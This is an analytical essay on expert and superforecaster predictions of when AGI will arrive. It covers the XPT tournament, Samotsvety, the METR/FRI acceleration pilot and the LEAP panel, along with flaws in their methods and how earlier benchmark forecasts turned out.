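They also consider a forecaster with information that others lack. If each member of a 50-person group has a 10% chance of finding it, there is a 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% chance that nobody does. But one well-informed person barely moves a median, so she has to persuade many of her colleagues, which is difficult if her evidence is a general impression from years of following AI. The other two weaknesses they discuss are laziness and collusion, which organisers can limit by monitoring discussions and keeping team membership anonymous.

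In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 online participants. Everyone forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. A randomly chosen third could win $100 for accuracy, and another third, the reciprocal group, could win it for coming close to a panel of superforecasters. For the rest, the winners were drawn at random. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the group with no incentive. On a second measure, which covered people's whole range of uncertainty, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

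This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but the questions resolved in less than four weeks. Everyone could look up the same recent figures, so the likely true answer was also the obvious one to agree on. People forecasting AGI in 2050 have no such figures. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the gains may be modest and may extend only one to five years ahead.

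### The XPT's dates for AGI

Two of the questions dealt directly with AGI. For one, forecasters estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. Bostrom would be 127 in 2100, so forecasters presumably treated him as a stand-in for informed opinion.

The other question was about the date of "advanced AI", a unified system that passes four tests. It must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, do well on the interview-level APPS problems, and learn Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours of play or less. These tests are close to those in the Metaculus strong AGI question, with the Atari game in place of the model car.

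| Median forecast, October 2022 | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for advanced AI | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 | 2029 to 2100 |
| People answering | 27 to 34 | 12 to 24 | 5 to 9 |

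The two groups' forecasts for advanced AI were 14 years apart, and their probabilities that Bostrom would say AGI exists by 2050 differed by 25 percentage points. For 2100 the gap was only about 10 points, so they disagreed much more about when AGI would come than about whether it would come this century. The figures also come from far fewer than 169 people, and a median of five AI experts is just the middle expert's answer.

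On the day the tournament closed, Metaculus had medians of 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. The tests for advanced AI are harder than those for weak AGI and easier than those for strong AGI, so Metaculus users would probably have chosen a date in between. Even the XPT's experts gave a later date, 2046.

FRI also put some of the superforecasters' answers into researcher Ajeya Cotra's model. The model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It gave about a 20% chance by 2050 with the superforecasters' answers, compared with about 46% with Cotra's own 2020 inputs.

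### Different answers to similar questions

After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, FRI surveyed participants without prizes or group discussion. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. Superforecasters gave this a median chance of 13% by 2070, even though those who answered the Bostrom question had given a 20.5% chance that he would affirm AGI's existence by 2050. The survey's definition may have seemed harder to meet. More than twice as many superforecasters answered the survey as the Bostrom question, so the difference could also partly reflect who took part.

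Another inconsistency, which is harder to excuse, involves the survey's two questions about whether world output would ever exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year.

| Median forecast of 15% growth in a year | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| By 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the 2100 row should be at least as high as the 2070 row. Different crowds may explain the apparent conflict on Metaculus, but they are a less likely cause here because each group had the same number of answers in both rows. If the same people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves. The 2070 question called the event "transformative AI", while the 2100 question only described the growth, and the label may have brought different scenarios to mind.

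Even larger shares of participants agreed with a plain statement that AGI would arise within 50 years. About 38% of superforecasters agreed, but only about 26% gave AGI a 50% chance or more of arising by 2070. Among experts, 61% agreed with the statement and 36% gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070. Such large differences between answers to similar questions suggest that many participants had no settled date in mind, and that a median such as 2060 is less precise than it looks.

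### Why debate barely closed the gap

The teams' written summaries, which Hadshar quotes, show that forecasters disagreed about which trend to extend. On one team, members who expected advanced AI within a decade based their forecasts on the impressive models of the previous year or two, while their colleagues based theirs on some 75 years of AI research, during which many optimistic predictions had failed.

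Forecasters who gave earlier dates also cited the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models and more data will lead to AGI without new theory. They pointed to DeepMind's Gato, a single system trained on many kinds of task, as evidence that unified AI was possible. Forecasters who gave later dates thought deep learning would need at least one more breakthrough. They noted that most human behaviour has not been recorded in a form a model can learn from, and that wars or new laws could slow AI development.

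Some of the reasons for later dates concerned the tests. One team doubted that any developer would aim for exactly these four abilities, and thought that winning at Montezuma's Revenge "might not be top priority" even for a system that could do it. Another warned that researchers might choose a different game. Their 2060 forecast therefore depended partly on what they expected people to test, and the weak AGI question now has the same problem.

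Superforecasters moved closer to one another through discussion. The spread of their median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% over the tournament, and the spread of their forecasts about Bostrom shrank by 42%. Among AI experts, the spread grew by 35% for advanced AI and more than tripled for the Bostrom forecasts, although one person could cause most of that in such a small group. Superforecasters may have converged because they persuaded each other, but they also had a financial reason to move towards the forecasts they expected from their peers.

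Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly by asking each participant to focus on at least 15 questions and encouraging work on more. According to his account, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, many superforecasters saw recent progress as another round of hype, and he found no way to make them look more closely. His main success was in referring someone who doubted that AI could understand cause and effect to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation. It seemed to McCluskey that the most general AI had gone from matching under 1% of human cognition to around 10% in a decade, but he couldn't turn this impression into evidence that would convince others.

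Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation, that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. However, someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable would make the same pattern of forecasts without this bias.

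The XPT's early closing date explains some of the difference between its forecasts and later ones, but perhaps not all of it. FRI contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most did not want to change their forecasts.

### Samotsvety's earlier dates

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group that Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and a third founder started as a team on the forecasting site INFER. They later invited people with strong track records, mostly from the public site Good Judgment Open. A few members are also superforecasters. Samotsvety (2022) says that some members joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

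In September 2022, eleven members gave a combined 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. Individual forecasts for the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. To combine the forecasts, the group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds for the rest. For example, if three remaining forecasts were 10%, 30% and 60%, their odds would be 0.11, 0.43 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is 0.41, which is a probability of 29%, compared with a simple average of 33%.

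Samotsvety's definition of AGI that year was almost identical to the one FRI used in its survey a few months later. Samotsvety's members gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042, while the XPT's superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070. A difference in definition can't explain this gap, and neither can the release of ChatGPT, because Samotsvety expected AGI sooner but answered before ChatGPT came out.

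Eight members met again on 21 January 2023 at the request of the research group Epoch. This time AGI meant an AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person whose general knowledge is in the top 5% and who can consult experts. To pass, it had to seem more human than at least a third of the human participants, in the opinion of at least half the judges. The organisers told members to follow the spirit of the definition and not its exact wording. Samotsvety (2023) reports these results:

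| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 |
| Range of individual forecasts | 20% to 40% | 44% to 75% | 67% to 93% | 2034 to 2060 |

The median of the eight dates is 2038, but two late ones, 2050 and 2060, raise the average to 2041. The group also published 2164 as the average year by which AGI would be 90% likely. That average overstates the group's certainty because it excludes two members who gave no such year, as they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving.

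The new forecasts implied roughly a 50% chance of AGI by late 2042, up from 32% in the September forecasts. Samotsvety says members had spent more time with current systems, seen new applications, and relied less on abstract starting estimates that tended to give later dates. Part of the increase probably also comes from a change in the definition of AGI, from AI that transforms the economy to AI that passes a conversation test. Members also thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without a conflict over Taiwan.

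Samotsvety warns that its track record comes mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that settled within 12 months. Members who find AI important may also have been more likely to take part. A reply to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives reasons to prefer the XPT, including its larger sample and its prizes. Only about 30 superforecasters answered the AGI questions, however, which makes the sample less of an advantage.

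According to the same reply, the XPT participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave the lowest probabilities of an AI catastrophe. This is weak evidence that they were right about AI. If the most worried participants overestimated how worried others were, they would have predicted their peers' forecasts badly even if their own view of AI was correct.

### How fast AI might improve after it can do research

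The XPT's and Samotsvety's dates don't cover the step from AGI to superintelligence. A short gap between the two is most plausible if AI systems can do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, worked with FRI on a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about this possibility.

They measured progress in "effective compute", which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. For the main question, participants forecast whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period ending by the close of 2028 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace.

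| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concludes that seeing AI succeed on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Almost all of the change in forecasts came from the superforecasters. Success on a benchmark of day-long research tasks would have been much less informative, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

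The deadline partly explains why the chance is only 18% or 20.5% even in a world where AI already outperforms researchers. The last two-year period that could count starts at the beginning of 2027, so AI that reached this level late in 2027 would have only about a year to raise the average. The same participants could expect a rapid acceleration in the 2030s without contradicting these forecasts.

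The larger disagreement was about the consequences. The survey included four extreme events, among them a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each event, compared with above 18% for the experts. A gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects.

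These medians come from 18 people whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two of them could change the medians a lot. METR treats the results as only suggestive. Still, the results show how someone could expect faster AI research and doubt that a system able to do every physical task would follow within a couple of years.

### Whether superforecasters knew enough about AI

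McCluskey's account supports a common objection to the XPT, that its superforecasters knew too little about AI. But he was just as unimpressed by the experts he met. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of them.

The medians also fit the objection poorly. The 9 AI experts and the whole group of 23 or 24 experts, which included specialists in nuclear weapons and disease, both had a median of 2046 for advanced AI. Their median forecasts for Bostrom's verdict by 2050 were half a percentage point apart. If knowledge of AI led people to earlier dates, the AI experts should have given earlier dates than the other experts. The visible divide was between superforecasters and people who work on existential risks of any kind.

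Superforecasters and experts also gave similar forecasts for AI's scores on three benchmarks in 2030, according to a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) report quoted by Astral Codex Ten. They seem to have disagreed mainly about whether high scores would mean general intelligence. But FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress on questions that have since resolved, superforecasters more than experts, which lends the objection some support.

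The usual reply is that experts are biased too, because people who expect AI to matter soon are more likely to study it. A panel of AI specialists would therefore lean towards early dates even if each of them reasoned well. This bias was almost unavoidable in the METR pilot, because the organisers invited experts for their experience in AI research or in forecasting AI.

Five of Samotsvety's eleven forecasters in 2022 had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. Together they gave a 26% chance of AGI within 20 years, compared with 32% for the whole group, and a slightly higher chance by 2100 (77% compared with 73%). The difference was larger for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070, which they put at 23%, compared with 38% for the whole group. In this group, prior engagement with effective altruism seems to have affected forecasts of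 the risk from AI more than forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Samotsvety also combines strong forecasting records with some study of AI. Most members had at least skimmed a long report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and they discussed it over several weekly meetings. About five had some AI expertise. The co-founder who collected the 2022 forecasts trusts Samotsvety more than a general panel of superforecasters, though he admits he is biased about his own group. He places even more trust in individuals with good judgement who have spent far longer on the subject.

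Their earlier dates could mean that studying AI changes good forecasters' minds, or that people who already expected AGI soon were the ones willing to spend weeks reading about it. To tell these apart, organisers could give a random half of a panel of superforecasters a course on AI, then compare the two halves' dates. The XPT gave superforecasters something fairly close to such a course, with months of access to specialists, and their views barely changed. But by McCluskey's account few of those specialists knew much about machine learning, and dozens of other questions took attention away from AGI.

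## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT's AGI forecasts came from about 30 superforecasters and a handful of AI specialists in 2022. FRI now runs a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people roughly every month. LEAP started in June 2025, and FRI plans to continue it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public took part in the first three rounds, or "waves".

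### Who is on the panel

FRI wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. It invited highly cited computer scientists, economists who study new technology, people who had worked on leading AI models or at well-funded AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. It also asked each invitee to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

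| Field | Experts | Who they include |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 76 | 41 professors; 10 of the 200 most-cited authors in AI |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economics | 68 | 54 professors |
| AI policy | 119 | staff of Brookings, RAND, Epoch AI, GovAI and similar organisations |

Of the roughly 4,000 people on FRI's lists for the four fields, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry. Such low rates could distort the results if the people who answered have unusual views. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited, and that 8% of respondents worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited.

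To correct for this, FRI gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups. It adjusts for age, gender, experience, education, continent and these two affiliations, and weights the four fields equally. After weighting, 12% of the panel has ties to effective altruism and 16% comes from top labs. The main results barely changed, which suggests that the imbalances FRI measured did not drive them. However, weighting assumes that the lab employees who answered think like those who did not. This may not hold, because an engineer who expects AGI within two years might see little point in joining a three-year survey.

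### What panelists do each month

Each wave has five or six forecasting questions. In the first three waves, experts typically spent 44 minutes on a survey and superforecasters 90. FRI pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, and adds prizes for accuracy.

For yes-or-no questions, FRI uses the Brier score. For quantities, panelists usually give a lower quartile, a median and an upper quartile, and the penalty for each depends on the direction of the error. With a lower quartile, an overestimate costs three times as much as an underestimate of the same size. Suppose a panelist is forecasting a year and considers moving her lower quartile one year later. Her penalty will grow by 0.75 if the event comes before that date and shrink by 0.25 if it comes after. If she believes there is a 25% chance that it comes before, the expected change is

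0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.

She has nothing to gain by moving the date in either direction, so she does best to report the lower quartile she believes in.

Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three waves, the experts wrote more than 460,000 words, averaging 92 per explanation. Human and AI judges award prizes for the best explanations, and FRI keeps the judging criteria secret so that panelists can't write to suit them. Some questions come from panelists' earlier answers. In Wave 1, panelists listed the main cognitive limitations of AI, and in Wave 2 they forecast how many of the panel's experts would still consider each limitation serious in 2030.

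In their explanations, experts drew opposite conclusions from the same events. One wrote that progress since the release of ChatGPT gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another thought progress over roughly the same period had been immense and could lead to highly autonomous systems within five years. Those who expected rapid progress often cited METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, or the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Those who expected slow progress cited shortages of energy and good training data, or thought that AI would need a fundamentally new design.

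### The AGI forecasts of Wave 8

FRI asked the panel about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, in all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
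- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this a demanding definition. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would fail if it were mediocre at one other office job. But the AI doesn't need a body, so the robotics that may delay strong AGI on Metaculus are irrelevant here. Because the standard is fixed at 2025, professionals who become more productive by using AI don't raise it.

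The cost limit is generous. If an accountant costs her employer $60 an hour, an AI that does an hour of her work for $300 still qualifies. Few companies would replace her at that price, so AGI in this sense could exist for some time before it took many jobs. The system must also be for sale, so one that a developer keeps for its own use doesn't count. This could matter, because Anthropic had already chosen to withhold its Mythos model, as some panelists pointed out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

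A footnote to the Wave 8 results gives a different definition, an AI that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard of performance but drops the cost limit and the requirement to succeed in every occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute presents the AGI dates with the longer definition.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

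The experts' dates are conditional forecasts, so they consider AGI by 2050 less likely than not. Multiplying their conditional probabilities by 80% gives rough overall probabilities.

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because the 80% and the dates are separate medians and may come from different experts.

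In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, but in LEAP they expect AGI three years earlier than experts do. The two projects use different definitions and different kinds of experts. The XPT recruited people who worked on existential risks, while LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers who don't work on them.

Wave 8 also included a question about when AI would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Both groups expect about two decades to pass between this milestone and the panel recognizing AGI, partly because software is only one occupation and an 80% success rate would be poor for a professional. The software forecasts may prove too cautious. During the survey, METR reported a model that could already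 handle tasks of just over three hours at that success rate, close to what the panel had expected by the end of 2026.

### Dating AGI by a vote

The AGI forecasts are about when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it first exists. FRI settles questions with published data where it can. Otherwise, Murphy and colleagues plan to ask the panelists for their best judgement at the time. No dataset compares AI with strong professionals in every office job, so a vote is a practical solution. A vote also avoids two problems with other AGI questions, because nobody has to run an Atari game and the answer does not depend on one market's creator.

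However, a vote means that panelists have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. The probability they report is

P(majority agrees) = P(AGI) × P(majority agrees, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(majority agrees, given no AGI).

Two people with quite different views of AI can therefore give the same answer.

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance of a majority if AGI exists | Chance of a majority if it does not | Forecast |
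|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 90% | 88% | 8% | 80% |
| Tom | 75% | 98% | 26% | 80% |

Maria is more confident that AGI will arrive, but she expects some experts to keep denying it. Tom worries that the panel will be too easily impressed.

The date has the same problem. Panelists would have to judge whether an AI outperforms strong professionals in fields they may know nothing about, and could take years to reach a majority. People already disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. A 2050 date for the vote implies that AGI would arrive earlier if the panel is slow to agree, or later if it agrees too readily.

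The voters will also change, since FRI has committed to three years of surveys and a vote in 2050 would need a largely new panel. In Wave 1, FRI told participants that 40% of the panel's experts were computer scientists, but the published figure for the first three waves is 22%. This gap probably matters little. Murphy and colleagues found significant differences in 7.8% of 408 comparisons between the four fields' forecasts, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But the groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed real differences.

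Panelists may also have a stake in the result. Someone who forecast 2050 would lose points if the panel recognised AGI in 2035, which gives her a small reason to vote no. FRI plans to reward honest votes, possibly through reciprocal scoring, and one vote among hundreds has little influence on the majority.

### The "rapid progress" question

In Wave 1, FRI described three scenarios for how AI could develop by the end of 2030. They describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, even if laws or habits prevent people from using it.

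| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Quick improvements to existing technologies, with human assistants | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
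| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, with occasional help | Do both in any US home, without help | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |
| Experts' average answer | 28% | 49% | 23% |

LEAP's rapid progress scenario is the closest it has come to a superintelligence milestone. The first version of the paper, released on 10 November 2025, reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. It cited this as evidence that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

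But FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress, not how probable each scenario was. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out the wording, and titotal then explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A predicted share of votes equals a forecaster's own probability for a scenario only in special cases, such as when she is sure that every panelist will choose the correct scenario.

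Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate". She answers 23%, although she sees no chance that most panelists will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. His average forecast is also 23%, which equals the probability he gives to most panelists choosing "rapid".

Disagreement within the panel usually makes an unlikely scenario look more likely. If an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, expects 80% of panelists to recognise it if it happens, and expects 10% to choose it even if it doesn't, her answer should be

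0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 17%.

Under the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% would correspond to a belief of about 19%. Nobody knows what the experts assumed about their colleagues, so there is no reliable way to convert the published answers into probabilities.

The words "best match" also caused confusion. An expert who expected AI to stay at its 2025 level had no matching scenario and would presumably pick "slow", even though *A major flaw* describes that scenario as already extremely aggressive. Likewise, "rapid" could be the best match in 2030 even if no robot could repair a pipe. According to a comment on titotal's post, FRI quickly accepted this criticism and promised to revise the report.

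FRI later corrected the larger error too. The report now describes the average expert as predicting that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The Wave 8 AGI question avoids this mistake because FRI asked for the probability of one defined event, that a majority of the panel would agree. The 80% is therefore a probability, though the forecast still depends on other people's opinions.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also objects that FRI's blog post on Wave 5 left out important nuance from the full report about when AI will beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment maintains the list of superforecasters from which LEAP recruits, so it has an interest in how people see them.

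In Waves 9 and 10, FRI told panelists to assume one of the scenarios and forecast what would follow, so they no longer had to guess how colleagues would vote. Assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median expert in Wave 9 gave a 10% chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With slow progress, the figure was 2%.

Wave 10, which ended on 7 July 2026, was about the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, compared with about 2% a year recently, and gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Most experts seem to expect that even an AI that rivals the best human minds by 2030 would change the economy gradually. Neither wave's published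 highlights include a new date for AGI or any date for superintelligence.

### How the same people changed their views

LEAP follows individuals, so unlike the Metaculus medians, it can show whether forecasters changed their minds. In Wave 8, FRI repeated a Wave 1 question about AI's impact on society by 2040, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

The question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("century") and agriculture at level 9 ("millennium"). Level 10 is for events on the scale of the rise of humans. Panelists gave a probability for each level, and FRI calculated each person's average level.

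| Average level expected by 2040 | Wave 1 | Wave 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The experts' increase of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. Superforecasters moved about twice as far and nearly caught up with the experts. In Wave 1, they most often considered "technology of the decade" the likeliest level, and nine months later they most often chose "technology of the century".

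Individual forecasts changed more than these averages show, and in both directions. 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. So participants did not generally come to expect a greater impact from AI; only slightly more of them moved in that direction than in the other.

FRI considers the question too subjective to resolve, so nobody will be scored on it, and in Wave 1 the only prizes were for thoughtful explanations. The question is also about AI's effect on society, which could grow without AGI. Repeating the AGI question would be more informative, and Murphy and colleagues plan to ask recurring questions roughly once a year.

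### The disagreement behind the medians

The experts' AGI quartiles, 2039 and 2065, probably understate the range of opinion on the panel. FRI usually calculates such figures by taking the median of the experts' lower quartiles and the median of their upper quartiles. This measures how uncertain a typical expert is, but not how much the experts disagree with one another.

To measure both, Murphy and colleagues fit a probability curve to each expert's answers and combine all the curves. The variance of the combined curve, a measure of its spread, has two parts:

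total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' average forecasts.

For example, suppose one expert's forecast for AGI averages 2040 and another's averages 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance within each forecast is 10² = 100. The averages are each 10 years from their midpoint, 2050, so the variance between them is also 100. Uncertainty and disagreement therefore each account for half of the total variance.

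Uncertainty within individual experts' forecasts accounted for 49% of the variance, and disagreement between experts for 51%, across the questions in Waves 1 to 3 that allowed this calculation. Among the public, disagreement accounted for 63%.

FRI has not published this split for the AGI date. If it is similar, the combined range would be about 1.4 times as wide as the typical expert's, since 1/√0.49 ≈ 1.43. The panel's forecasts of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 fit this ratio well. The typical expert's quartiles were 9% and 28%, and the combined curve's were 7.3% and 34.6%. Stretching the AGI quartiles by the same factor around 2050 gives a range from about 2034 to 2071. This range is still conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists.

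## How AI forecasts have fared when the questions resolved

Nobody can check the AGI forecasts yet. But the same platforms and panels have also forecast test scores, company revenues and competition results, and many of those questions now have answers.

### The MATH and MMLU forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. The four included MMLU, the multiple-choice exams in the strong AGI criteria, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%.

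| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach about 52% in 2025, so AI made nearly four years of expected progress in one year.

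The size of the MATH error was partly due to chance. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and the result came out on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' mistake was to give almost no probability to a jump of that size.

The Hypermind forecasters' errors are partly excusable, because the prize money came to about $20 per person for each question and the software limited how wide a range they could enter. Neither excuse applies to Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. The June 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

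Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored the forecasts for June 2023, including his own from the previous July. The MATH score had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again, although they had an extra month of information.

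Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The ranking is weak evidence because it covers only two benchmarks, and because the XPT had no question for 2023, so he compared its forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus users expected by August 2023. Still, the superforecasters' early forecasts look poor, since they gave only a 5% chance that the top score on MATH would pass 55% by 2024, when Minerva had already reached 50%. Steinhardt notes that Minerva appeared close to the deadline for those forecasts and that the experts may have heard about it sooner.

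### The XPT's first results

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its own scoring of the XPT, based on 38 resolved questions. The institute counts 172 questions in total, presumably treating each deadline as a separate question, so most are still unresolved. Four of the resolved questions were about AI test results, including whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

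| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts made the closer forecast every time, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

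The climate questions help explain why the experts' lead on AI did not extend to other subjects. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields, experts expected more from new technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore owe as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of AI.

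Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

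### LEAP's early outcomes

In late 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

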